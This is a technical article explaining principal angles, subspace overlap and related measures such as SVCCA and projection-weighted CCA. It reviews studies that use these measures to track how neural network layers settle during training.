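# Principal angles and subspace overlap for tracking change in neural network representations

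## Activation matrices, their two subspaces and the angles between them

Principal angles describe how two linear subspaces, such as two planes through the origin, lie relative to each other. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, so a pair of lines has one and a pair of planes has two. Subspace overlap summarizes the angles as a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Geometers developed principal angles in the nineteenth century, and statisticians began using them in the 1930s to relate two sets of measurements on the same people.

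Researchers now apply the same tools to neural networks. A network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron responds to the input with a number, its activation. Activations depend on the network's weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. They may want to know whether a particular layer still represents the same things at a later checkpoint or after the network is trained on a second task. They may also want to compare two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

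Comparing representations neuron by neuron reveals little, because two networks with different starting weights have no natural pairing between their neurons, and even within one network a combination of neurons can carry information that no single neuron carries. A subspace comparison avoids the pairing by treating the layer's neurons collectively. It also discards magnitudes, which can mislead because a direction that carries almost none of the layer's variation counts as much as one that carries nearly all of it.

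### The activation matrix

Running n inputs through a network and recording the activations of a layer with p neurons gives an n × p activation matrix X. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all n inputs. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) treats a neuron as the vector of its outputs over a dataset, which makes a layer a set of such vectors.

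In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each row usually represents one token (a word or a piece of a word) rather than a whole text. The p coordinates are often those of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) build their matrices this way in *Transformers learn factored representations*, so M sequences of L tokens give M × L rows.

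Most comparisons begin by centring X, which means subtracting each column's mean from its entries. After centring, a column's squared length is proportional to the neuron's variance, and the cosine of the angle between two columns is the correlation between the two neurons. Without centring, the strongest direction in the matrix may reflect only the layer's average activation.

The singular value decomposition then splits the centred matrix into simple pieces:

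X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece combines a pattern of responses across the inputs, uᵢ (a vector with n entries), a direction in neuron space, vᵢ (p entries), and a strength, sᵢ, called the singular value. The uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and their number r is the rank of X. The vᵢ are the principal components, and sᵢ² is proportional to the variance of the layer's activations along vᵢ. The list of these variances is called the spectrum.

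For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and receives four inputs. Neuron A responds to the inputs with (3, 3, −3, −3) and neuron B with (1, −1, 1, −1). These columns are perpendicular, so the singular values are their lengths, 6 and 2. Both columns have mean zero, so their variances are proportional to the squared lengths, 36 and 4. Neuron A therefore accounts for 90% of the layer's variance and neuron B for 10%.

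### Two subspaces

The columns of X span a subspace of Rⁿ, the space with one coordinate per input. Each vector in this column subspace is a response pattern that some weighted sum of the neurons produces. These patterns matter because the next layer starts by forming weighted sums. Suppose half of the inputs are cats and half are dogs. If the column subspace contains the pattern "+1 on every cat, −1 on every dog", a linear readout of the layer can separate the two on those inputs without error.

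The rows of X span a subspace of Rᵖ, the space with one coordinate per neuron. This row subspace contains the directions along which the activations vary. A direction perpendicular to it corresponds to a weighted sum of neuron activations that stays constant over all n inputs.

Each coordinate of a vector in a column subspace corresponds to an input, so two column subspaces are comparable only if both matrices come from the same inputs in the same order. The neurons may differ in identity and number, which lets a researcher compare a layer of 512 neurons in one network with a layer of 2,048 in another. In a row subspace, each coordinate corresponds to a neuron. A row comparison therefore needs the same neurons on both sides, as in two checkpoints of one network or a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The inputs may differ, so a researcher can collect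 activations on two tasks and test whether the network uses the same directions for both. Row comparisons between independently trained networks are meaningless because neuron 17 in one does not correspond to neuron 17 in the other.

The two subspaces also differ in which changes to X leave them unchanged. Multiplying X on the right by an invertible p × p matrix A makes each new neuron a mixture of the old ones but preserves the column subspace. Every column of XA is a combination of columns of X, and since X = (XA)A⁻¹, every column of X is also a combination of columns of XA. In the toy layer, replacing neurons A and B with their sum and difference gives (4, 2, −2, −4) and (2, 4, −4, −2). These activations differ from those of the original neurons, but the pair spans the same plane in R⁴.

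Centring also removes offsets, so the full column subspace does not change under any invertible affine map (a mixing plus a shift). *Insights on representational similarity* calls this invariance "especially apt for neural networks", since a layer's output typically goes through an affine map before the network uses it further.

Conversely, reordering, duplicating or invertibly mixing the inputs leaves the row subspace unchanged, while mixing the neurons generally changes it. Applying the same rotation of neuron space to both checkpoints preserves the angles between their row subspaces, but rotating only one checkpoint changes them.

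When a layer's p neurons are linearly independent over the inputs, X has rank p and its rows span all of Rᵖ. This is usually the case once n comfortably exceeds p and the activations contain some noise. In the toy layer, for example, the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) span the whole plane. Any two checkpoints of full rank then have the same row subspace, and every angle between them is zero regardless of what training did. A row comparison is therefore informative only after the researcher decides which directions to keep.

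### Cutting the rank

The standard remedy is to keep only the k leading directions, v₁ to vₖ for the row subspace and u₁ to uₖ for the column subspace. Column comparisons do not strictly need this truncation, but researchers often apply it there too. The usual reason, given in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), is that most of the variability in a learned representation lies in a low-dimensional subspace, leaving many noisy directions.

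There are two common ways to choose k. One is to fix it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, a study of how training stages change language models, use k = 50 and repeat their main measurement at 32 and 64 to check that it holds. The other is to fix a share of the variance. Shai and colleagues compute the cumulative explained variance,

CEV(k) = (s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + … + sᵣ²),

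and take the smallest k that brings it to 95%. A variance rule adapts to the layer, at the cost of giving different dimensions at different checkpoints. In the toy layer a 90% threshold keeps one direction and a 95% threshold keeps both.

The cut weakens the invariance that made column subspaces attractive. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes such a cut before it compares column subspaces. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that SVCCA is unaffected by an invertible remixing only if the remixing leaves the retained subspace unchanged.

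The toy layer shows how badly this can fail. With k = 1, the retained response pattern is neuron A's. Shrinking neuron A tenfold, to (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3), is an invertible change that the next layer could undo by multiplying one weight by ten. But neuron A's column now has length 0.6 and neuron B's has length 2, so the leading pattern becomes neuron B's. The truncated subspaces before and after the change are therefore perpendicular, even though the full column subspaces are identical. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes this trade as one that gains well-posedness but loses the invariance.

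Truncated column subspaces do not change if the remixing is a rotation or reflection of neuron space, possibly with a uniform rescaling, because every uᵢ stays the same and all the strengths are multiplied by the same factor. Taking the sum and difference of neurons A and B is a change of this kind, so the leading pattern remains proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1). The leading row direction does change, rotating by 45° from the axis of neuron A to the diagonal.

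A cut can also be unstable. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, illustrate this with a 2 × 2 matrix that has 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is (1, 0). A perturbation of roughly size ε changes the matrix to one with 1s on the diagonal and ε off it, whose leading direction is (1, 1)/√2. The leading direction rotates by 45° however small ε is.

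The gap in the spectrum at the point of the cut governs the swing. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970, which Chen and colleagues set out, bounds the sine of the largest angle by ‖E‖/Δ, where ‖E‖ is the size of the perturbation and Δ is the distance between the retained eigenvalues of one matrix and the discarded eigenvalues of the other. In the example, ‖E‖ = √2·ε and Δ = 2ε, so the bound is 0.707, the sine of 45°, and the example attains it exactly.

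For activations, the relevant matrix is the covariance XᵀX/(n − 1), whose eigenvalues are the layer's variances along its principal directions. If directions 50 and 51 have nearly equal variance, a tiny amount of training or a new sample of inputs can swap their order, and the largest angle at k = 50 will then be large. At k = 51 the subspace contains both directions, so that angle may vanish. Computing the angles at several values of k helps guard against this and takes little extra computation.

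### Projectors and principal angles

A subspace has infinitely many orthonormal bases (sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span it), so comparing basis vectors entry by entry does not compare subspaces. For example, two bases for the same plane can differ by a rotation, which can make their entries very different. Chen and colleagues begin with this problem, and one of their solutions is to compare projectors.

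Let Q be a matrix whose k columns form an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The orthogonal projector P = QQᵀ sends any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. Replacing Q by QR, where R is any k × k rotation, gives (QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ, so every orthonormal basis of the subspace yields the same P. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, so P² = P, and the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals k. The singular value decomposition supplies the columns of Q directly, as the first k of the uᵢ for a column subspace and the first k of the vᵢ for a row subspace. Bases obtained in other ways must be orthonormalised first. Shai and colleagues do this for the subspaces they obtain from regression coefficients, because the scale and skew of the coefficients, which are arbitrary, would otherwise affect the measured alignment.

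The angles themselves come from a search. Among all pairs of unit vectors, u from one subspace and v from the other, find the pair with the smallest angle between them:

cos θ₁ = max uᵀv.

The vectors that form the smallest angle, θ₁, are the first principal vectors, u₁ and v₁. (These generally differ from the singular vectors of X that carry the same letters above.) The second angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between any vector u in the first subspace perpendicular to u₁ and any vector v in the second perpendicular to v₁. Repeating the search, with each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones from its subspace, until one subspace has no directions left gives the angles 0° ≤ θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₖ ≤ 90°. For example, two planes in ordinary space, like two pages of an open book, share the line along the spine, so θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ is the angle at which the planes meet.

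This search is unnecessary in practice, because the angles can be computed from a single matrix. Let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of M = Q₁ᵀQ₂. To prove this, note that any unit vector in the first subspace has the form u = Q₁y and any unit vector in the second has the form v = Q₂z, where y and z are also unit vectors. Then uᵀv = yᵀMz, and u is perpendicular to an earlier u₁ = Q₁y₁ exactly when y is perpendicular to y₁. The search over u and v is therefore equivalent to a search over y and z for the largest value of yᵀMz, with the same perpendicularity conditions at each step. By a standard characterisation, the successive maxima are the singular values of M.

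The geometry came before the statistics, the reverse of the order in most textbook accounts. Angles between flat spaces of arbitrary dimension appear in Jordan's *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions* of 1875. Hotelling came to them from statistics in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). He wanted to relate, for example, a person's scores on several mental tests to several physical measurements, in a way that did not depend on how the measurements were combined. In his example, the result should be the same whether a table lists shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, or shoulder height and full stature.

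He solved this by finding the weighted sum of one set and the weighted sum of the other that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair among combinations uncorrelated with the previous ones, and so on. He called the correlations of these pairs canonical correlations. He also noted that if each variable is a point in a space with one coordinate per person, and its coordinates sum to zero, then each set of variables spans a subspace and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. With inputs in place of people and neurons in place of variables, the same method compares the column subspaces of two activation matrices.

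Hotelling also proved that the canonical correlations and functions of them are the only quantities that stay fixed under invertible linear changes within each set. So if a similarity score is computed from the correlations among two layers' neurons and doesn't change under any invertible linear remixing of either layer, it must be a function of the principal angles between the full column subspaces.

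The singular-value method dates from Björck and Golub (1973), *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*. The usual approach at the time was to form the products AᵀA, BᵀB and AᵀB from the two data matrices, which can lose information to rounding. Björck and Golub instead computed an orthonormal basis from each matrix and took the singular values of the product of the bases.

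They also dealt with small angles, which are hard to recover accurately from their cosines. The cosine of θ differs from 1 by only about θ²/2, so in single-precision arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, an angle below roughly 0.02° is indistinguishable from zero. For such angles they computed the sines instead, which are the singular values of (I − P₁)Q₂, the component of the second basis orthogonal to the first subspace. This can matter when comparing two checkpoints saved moments apart.

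They also show that the sensitivity of the angles to errors in a data matrix depends essentially on its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This matters when deciding whether to cut the rank. If a layer's smallest singular value is a thousandth of its largest, its condition number is 1,000, and an error of one part in a million in the activations can move the angles by about a thousandth of a radian. This effect grows in proportion as the smallest singular value shrinks, so the full column subspace of a real layer may be mathematically well defined but poorly determined by the data.

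Principal angles give more information than a count of shared dimensions. The number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection, but two subspaces that intersect only at the origin can still be nearly parallel, like two lines 5° apart. In an appendix, Shai and colleagues mistakenly treat "no common direction" as equivalent to "orthogonal". The dimension of the sum of two subspaces equals the sum of their dimensions whenever they share only the origin. Orthogonality is a much stronger condition that requires every principal angle to be 90°.

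### One number from many angles

A list of fifty angles for every layer at every checkpoint is hard to plot, so researchers reduce it. The overlap is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = tr(P₁P₂)/k.

The two expressions agree because tr(P₁P₂) = tr(Q₁Q₁ᵀQ₂Q₂ᵀ) equals the sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The overlap is also the expected squared length of a random unit vector from one subspace after it is projected onto the other, which is often a more useful way to read it. An overlap of 0.8 means that the projection preserves 80% of the squared length on average.

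For the column subspaces of centred matrices, this overlap is the mean squared canonical correlation, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also calls by an older name, Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination. Some papers, such as *On Linear Identifiability*, average the cosines without squaring them. *On Linear Identifiability* uses this mean as a proxy for whether one representation is a linear transform of another. The mean is 1 if it is, and 0 if the two are entirely uncorrelated. Since a cosine between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, the mean correlation is at least as large as the overlap, and values from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

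The distance between projectors carries the same information as the overlap. Expanding the square, with ‖·‖_F for the square root of the sum of squared entries,

‖P₁ − P₂‖²_F = tr(P₁) + tr(P₂) − 2tr(P₁P₂) = 2k − 2Σcos²θᵢ = 2Σsin²θᵢ.

So the overlap is 1 − ‖P₁ − P₂‖²_F/(2k), and for a given k, either the overlap or ‖P₁ − P₂‖_F can be calculated from the other. Chen and colleagues give the same identity and a similar one for the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The spectral norm of P₁ − P₂ is sin θₖ, the sine of the largest angle.

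The largest angle is a worst-case summary, since it reaches 90° when one of the k directions becomes orthogonal to the other subspace, even if the remaining k − 1 have not moved. The geodesic distance, √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²) with the angles in radians, combines all the angles. It is the length of the shortest path between the two subspaces in the Grassmann manifold, the set of all k-dimensional subspaces. Unlike the overlap, it grows steadily as an angle increases. The squared cosine is almost flat near 0° and 90°, so if every angle goes from 0° to 10°, the overlap drops only from 1 to 0.97. The geodesic distance and the angles themselves are therefore more sensitive than the overlap to slow drift between neighbouring checkpoints.

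Hotelling summarized the angles by the product of their cosines, which he called the vector correlation. It is zero if any angle is 90°, and with many dimensions it shrinks toward zero even for subspaces that overlap considerably.

Two hypothetical layers, each compared at k = 50, illustrate how much the choice matters. In the first, training has left 25 directions unchanged and replaced the other 25 with perpendicular ones. In the second, training has tilted all 50 directions by 45°.

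| Summary | 25 kept, 25 replaced | All 50 tilted by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, mean of cos²θ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean cosine | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ‖P₁ − P₂‖²_F | 50 | 50 |
| Largest angle | 90° | 45° |
| Geodesic distance (radians) | 7.85 | 5.55 |
| Product of cosines | 0 | 0.00000003 |

The overlap can be the same for a layer that swapped half of its directions and a layer that shifted all of them partway. The sorted list of angles distinguishes the two cases, which matters to a researcher studying what a network forgot.

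If two subspaces have different dimensions, k₁ < k₂, the matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ has k₁ singular values, so there are k₁ angles. Normalizing the overlap then requires choosing a dimension, and Shai and colleagues divide tr(P₁P₂) by the smaller one. With this choice, an overlap of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, not that the two coincide, and 0 still means that they are perpendicular.

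Dividing by √(k₁k₂) instead gives a score that reaches 1 only for identical subspaces. A 10-dimensional subspace inside a 40-dimensional one scores 1 when the divisor is the smaller dimension, but 10/√400 = 0.5 when it is √(k₁k₂). If a layer keeps its old directions and adds new ones, the first score therefore stays at 1 while the second falls. The better divisor depends on whether the question is if the old directions remain or if the subspace has changed at all.

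When the subspaces have different dimensions, k₁ < k₂, the squared projector distance ‖P₁ − P₂‖²_F equals (k₂ − k₁) + 2Σsin²θᵢ, so it cannot be zero. The spectral norm of P₁ − P₂ is always 1 in this case, because the larger subspace must contain a direction perpendicular to the smaller. Both distances are best used for subspaces of equal dimension.

### Chance overlap and a worked example

Interpreting an overlap requires knowing the overlap expected between unrelated subspaces. Take a fixed unit vector in d-dimensional space and a k-dimensional subspace whose orientation is uniformly random. The length of the vector's projection onto the subspace depends only on their relative orientation, so we can instead fix the subspace as the span of the first k coordinate axes and let the unit vector be uniformly random. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected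 value of 1/d. The squared length of its projection onto the first k axes is therefore k/d on average.

Now apply this to each of the k basis vectors of the first subspace. The expected value of tr(P₁P₂) is k × k/d, and dividing by k gives

expected overlap = k/d.

This holds even if only one of the two subspaces is random. When the dimensions differ and we divide by the smaller, the same argument gives k₂/d, where k₂ is the larger dimension, so widening the larger subspace raises the score even when the two are unrelated. For row subspaces, d is the number of neurons p. For column subspaces of centred matrices, d is n − 1, because centring makes the entries of each column sum to zero.

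Ruscio and Thompson give the chance baseline, k/d, alongside their definition of overlap. With their default k = 50 and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the baseline is 0.012, so an overlap of 0.10 would be about eight times chance. In a layer of 100 neurons, the same k gives a baseline of 0.5.

An example in three dimensions brings the definitions together. Let the first subspace be the plane spanned by e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0), and the second the plane spanned by e₁ and w = (0, 1/2, √3/2). Both pairs are orthonormal, so they can serve as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ contains the four dot products between the bases:

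e₁·e₁ = 1, e₁·w = 0, e₂·e₁ = 0, e₂·w = 1/2.

It is diagonal, with singular values 1 and 1/2. The principal angles are therefore 0° and 60°, so the planes share the line through e₁ and meet along it at 60°. The overlap is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. As a check, ‖P₁ − P₂‖²_F = 2(0 + 3/4) = 1.5, which gives the same overlap, 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625. The mean cosine is 0.75, and the geodesic distance is π/3 ≈ 1.05.

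An overlap of 0.625 is typical of two random planes in three dimensions, so it is not evidence that the planes are unusually close or unusually far apart. It is slightly below the chance average of 2/3, or about 0.667, but the 60° angle between these planes is the median for random pairs. This is because the cosine of the angle between two random planes in R³ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

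The baseline is high because the space is too small for the two subspaces to be orthogonal. Two planes through the origin of R³ always share at least a line, so one of the two squared cosines is 1 regardless of the data, and the overlap cannot drop below 0.5. In general, two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space share at least 2k − d dimensions whenever 2k exceeds d. The same constraint produces perfect canonical correlations when two layers together have more neurons than there are inputs, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* notes in explaining why SVCCA has to truncate.

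## Watching layers settle during training

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared the layers of image classifiers during training with the same layers at the end of training. It used canonical correlations, which are the cosines of the principal angles between two column subspaces, and found that layers near the input reach their final representation first. Canonical correlations then became a popular way to follow training. Most later work agrees about the order in which layers settle, but how early a layer appears to settle depends on the measure.

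### SVCCA step by step

SVCCA starts from the activation matrices of two layers on the same inputs. It computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keeps the leading directions that explain 99% of the variance. It then finds the canonical correlations ρᵢ between the two retained column subspaces and averages them:

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m,

where m is the smaller of the two retained dimensions. Unlike the overlap, this average does not square the cosines.

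The paper gives two versions of the 99% rule. The main text refers to variance, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. The two versions can keep very different numbers of directions. If a layer has one singular value of 100 and a hundred of 1, the first direction carries 99.01% of the variance, so the variance rule keeps one direction, while the appendix rule keeps 99.

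The cut comes first because canonical correlations don't measure magnitude. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A exactly and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 carry other useful information. B and C have identical canonical correlations with A, even though A captures everything useful in B but only part of what is useful in C. Cutting first reduces B to 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200.

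However, this difference appears only in the number of directions kept. The average divides by the smaller dimension, so A scores 1 against both B and C, with or without the cut. The cut changes the score when both layers are noisy. For example, two 200-dimensional layers might share 50 directions, while their other 150 are uncorrelated noise that carries less than 1% of each layer's variance in total. Their mean correlation is then 0.25 without the cut and 1 with it.

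Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so they produce many activations. To compare a layer with itself at another point in training, Raghu and colleagues treat each position in each image as a row and each filter as a column. Positions in two different layers have no natural match, so to compare different layers they treat each image as a row and each combination of filter and position as a column.

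The second arrangement gives huge matrices, which the paper simplifies by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each filter's map of responses. If the dataset includes every shifted copy of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, the covariance matrix then splits exactly into small blocks that can be handled separately. The paper's rough estimates imply that this reduces computation by a factor of about n³ for an n × n map, or roughly 33,000 for a 32 × 32 map.

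### Lower layers first

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network, which has extra connections that skip over layers. At several points in training, they compared each layer with every layer of the finished network. Lower layers approached their final representations before higher ones, except for the very top layers. An LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, showed a similar order when trained to predict words.

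The grids also show the effect of keeping only the directions that make up 99% of the variance. Batch normalization layers rescale each neuron, which leaves the full column subspace unchanged, so without this truncation, each layer's score with the layer before it should be 1. The scores were slightly lower because rescaling changes which directions are kept.

Some of the bottom-up order could arise without any learning. Before its nonlinearity, a first convolutional layer computes weighted sums of the pixel values in a small patch. A 3 × 3 patch of a colour image has 27 values, so a layer with 64 such filters spans at most 27 dimensions, and random starting weights will almost always span all 27. Its full column subspace then stays the same from the first step to the last, however much the filters change. The nonlinearity and the 99% cut weaken this argument, but a lower layer may still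 start much closer to its final subspace than a higher one. A layer's score before training is therefore worth checking, as well as how soon the score approaches 1.

Raghu and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, freeze training, which stops updating layers one at a time from the bottom up. In the convolutional network, each layer's position sets when it stops, so layer 3 of 10 stops after 30% of total training time. The residual network follows the same schedule with blocks of layers. Frozen layers need no gradients, so a 10-layer network whose layers require equal computation would do 55% of the usual gradient work. Freezing also improved accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs.

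This supports the bottom-up order, but it's weaker evidence that SVCCA can show when a layer has finished learning, because the schedule froze layers at evenly spaced times regardless of their SVCCA scores. Later methods choose the time adaptively. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes Egeria, which freezes layers according to their training progress, and SmartFRZ, which uses an attention mechanism to choose which layers to freeze.

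Another experiment tested how many directions a layer needs to preserve the network's accuracy. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different starting weights, found the directions that corresponding layers shared most strongly, and projected a layer's output onto the top k of them. For a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512, without retraining. Keeping individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, required far more dimensions. Even 100 neurons gave lower accuracy than the first 20 shared directions, which suggests that each direction combines several neurons.

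Both baselines kept individual neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the leading principal components would have worked as well. It does show that averaging can mislead, because if 25 directions account for nearly all of the network's performance, a mean over every retained direction may mostly describe the others.

### Weighting the correlations

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio compared layers during training with their final state, using convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and LSTMs on two collections of text. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after the networks' performance had levelled off.

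Morcos and colleagues then checked whether the directions that settled early remained stable. They computed canonical directions between an early checkpoint and the midpoint of training, took the 100 most correlated and the 100 least correlated, and compared each group with the layer at other times. The first group remained stable, while the second soon became uncorrelated with the layer. The selection partly guarantees stability up to the midpoint, so the second half of training is better evidence. They interpret the unstable directions as noise, which is plausible because performance had stopped improving, but they did not remove those directions to see whether accuracy fell.

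Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let zⱼ be the response pattern of neuron j in the first layer, and hᵢ the layer's i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1. The weight of direction i is

αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩| / Σₗ Σⱼ|⟨hₗ, zⱼ⟩|,

and the distance between the layers is 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. A direction therefore counts for more if it accounts for more of the neurons' activity.

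The toy layer from the previous section had neurons A = (3, 3, −3, −3) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1), with lengths 6 and 2. A second layer has neurons (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, −3, −3, 3). The layers share only A's pattern, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The weights are 6/8 and 2/8, which gives a weighted similarity of 0.75.

Reversing the comparison changes the similarity to 0.25, because in the second layer the shared pattern has length 2 and the other has length 6. The score also loses some of the invariance of CCA. Shrinking neuron A tenfold leaves the canonical correlations unchanged but reduces the first similarity from 0.75 to 0.23. Hotelling's result implies that any score that uses more than the angles must lose some of this invariance.

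Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. In each pair of layers, between 20 and 199 dimensions contained a shared signal, which they rotated in the second layer, and the remaining dimensions contained independent, weaker noise. As fewer dimensions contained signal, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. The weighted mean remained largely stable, and SVCCA fell in between. Because they made the noise weaker than the signal, the test favours any method that discounts weak directions, and it doesn't show what happens when a weak direction is important to the network.

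When Morcos and colleagues averaged with projection weighting, the lower layers of the LSTMs settled before the higher ones, including in a deeper LSTM trained on the larger text collection. When they used the plain mean instead, the deeper network's pattern changed noticeably.

Keeping only the strongest direction is a more drastic way to discount the weak ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, took the top left singular vector of the features at each checkpoint and measured its angle to the corresponding vector in the trained network. The angle usually began at 70–80° and fell to about 10° for ordinary image classifiers, though one contrastive method ended near 30°. In their ResNet-50 classifiers, this direction explained more than half of the variance and the second explained less than a tenth. They found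 no consistent pattern for later vectors. The procedure they describe does not centre the features, so the leading vector may partly reflect average activation.

### Whether the order held up

The bottom-up order has held up fairly well. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* (2023) reports that shallower layers tend to converge faster and attributes this to flatter minima, which make their gradients more stable. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites faster convergence in shallow layers as contrary to the older intuition that lower layers learn more slowly because gradients vanish as they pass down the network.

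*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) was an early application of the method to language models. It examined what a network learns first, rather than which layer settles first, and found that information about parts of speech appeared before information about topic. During training, the model's recurrent layers became more similar to those of a network trained to tag words, while its embedding layers became less similar.

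The best evidence from transformers comes from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) covers five of the models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It compares the output of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer with their output at the last checkpoint, using linear CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions. Earlier layers settled sooner at every model size, and larger models settled sooner overall. After 20% of training, the largest model's CKA averaged about 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, compared with around 0.5 for the two smallest models.

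Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, found the same order in the three smallest of these models, but the layers settled much later. They summarized each layer by a dictionary of reference activations, each labelled with the text and token that produced it, and measured the share of labels that two checkpoints had in common. Only the first two layers reached their final state before training ended, and they did so in the last third. The gap between the two studies is partly due to their different ranges of model size, and probably also to their different measures, since CKA can be high once the strongest directions are in place, while a dictionary can keep changing.

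There is less agreement about the cause. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that the proposed explanations conflict. Shallow layers may stop changing because they have reached a good solution, or because their gradients have become too small to change them. A similarity score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A lower layer that settles early can still change in ways that matter. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) measured how much the weights of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, changed direction from one step to the next. The lower layers went through a long early period of large changes instead of stabilizing quickly. This doesn't directly contradict SVCCA, because weights can change while the column subspace stays the same. But the lower layers' responses to clean and corrupted images were most similar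 early in training and became less similar later.

Freezing from the bottom is not always best either. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on Chinese text. The model averaged 29.4% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when they froze the deeper half, 26.6% when they trained everything, and 25.4% when they froze the shallower half. C-Eval questions have four options, so all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and I put little weight on the ranking. The experiment also began with a trained model, whereas freeze training begins from scratch.

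### Channel subspaces in sparse and dense training

SVCCA and its variants compare column subspaces, but *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) tracks row subspaces in sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. It studies AC/DC, a method that alternates between dense phases, which train all the weights, and sparse phases, which train only the largest and hold the rest at zero. The study was designed to find out what the compute-heavy dense phases contribute.

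For a convolutional layer with C channels (one per filter), they arranged the responses to each image x as a matrix F(x) with a row for each channel and a column for each position. Averaging over the training images gives the C × C matrix

K = average of F(x)F(x)ᵀ.

Its leading eigenvectors are the combinations of channels that carry the most activation energy. They span what the previous section called a truncated row subspace, but without centring. Nittala and colleagues kept the top 2, 3, 5 or 10 eigenvectors and computed the overlap with the subspace from the previous epoch (pass through the data) and with the subspace from the first checkpoint of the current phase.

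Nittala and colleagues applied this to one layer of a ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights at zero, trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-category version of CIFAR-10. Each phase lasted 10 epochs, and they followed the first four cycles. The subspaces changed less in sparse phases than in dense ones, most visibly at ranks 5 and 10. In dense phases, the subspaces drifted further from where the phase began, but the overlap between consecutive epochs remained substantial. The researchers plot the overlaps without quoting values, so the result is qualitative.

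Chance adds little to the overlap here, because this layer has 256 channels in the standard ResNet-18 and the expected overlap between unrelated subspaces is only 0.04 even at rank 10. Not centring the activations matters more. If the average activation dominates the first eigenvector and barely changes, it alone contributes 0.5 to the overlap at rank 2, but only 0.1 at rank 10. This may be one reason the phases differ more clearly at higher ranks.

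Nittala and colleagues interpret the dense phases as rewiring the network and the sparse phases as consolidating the result. Their training experiments fit this account. Shortening the dense phases from 10 epochs to 3, and adding sparse epochs to compensate, reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the useful change probably happens early in a dense phase. The overlaps are weaker support, because they come from a single layer and some extra drift is expected when ten times as many weights can change.

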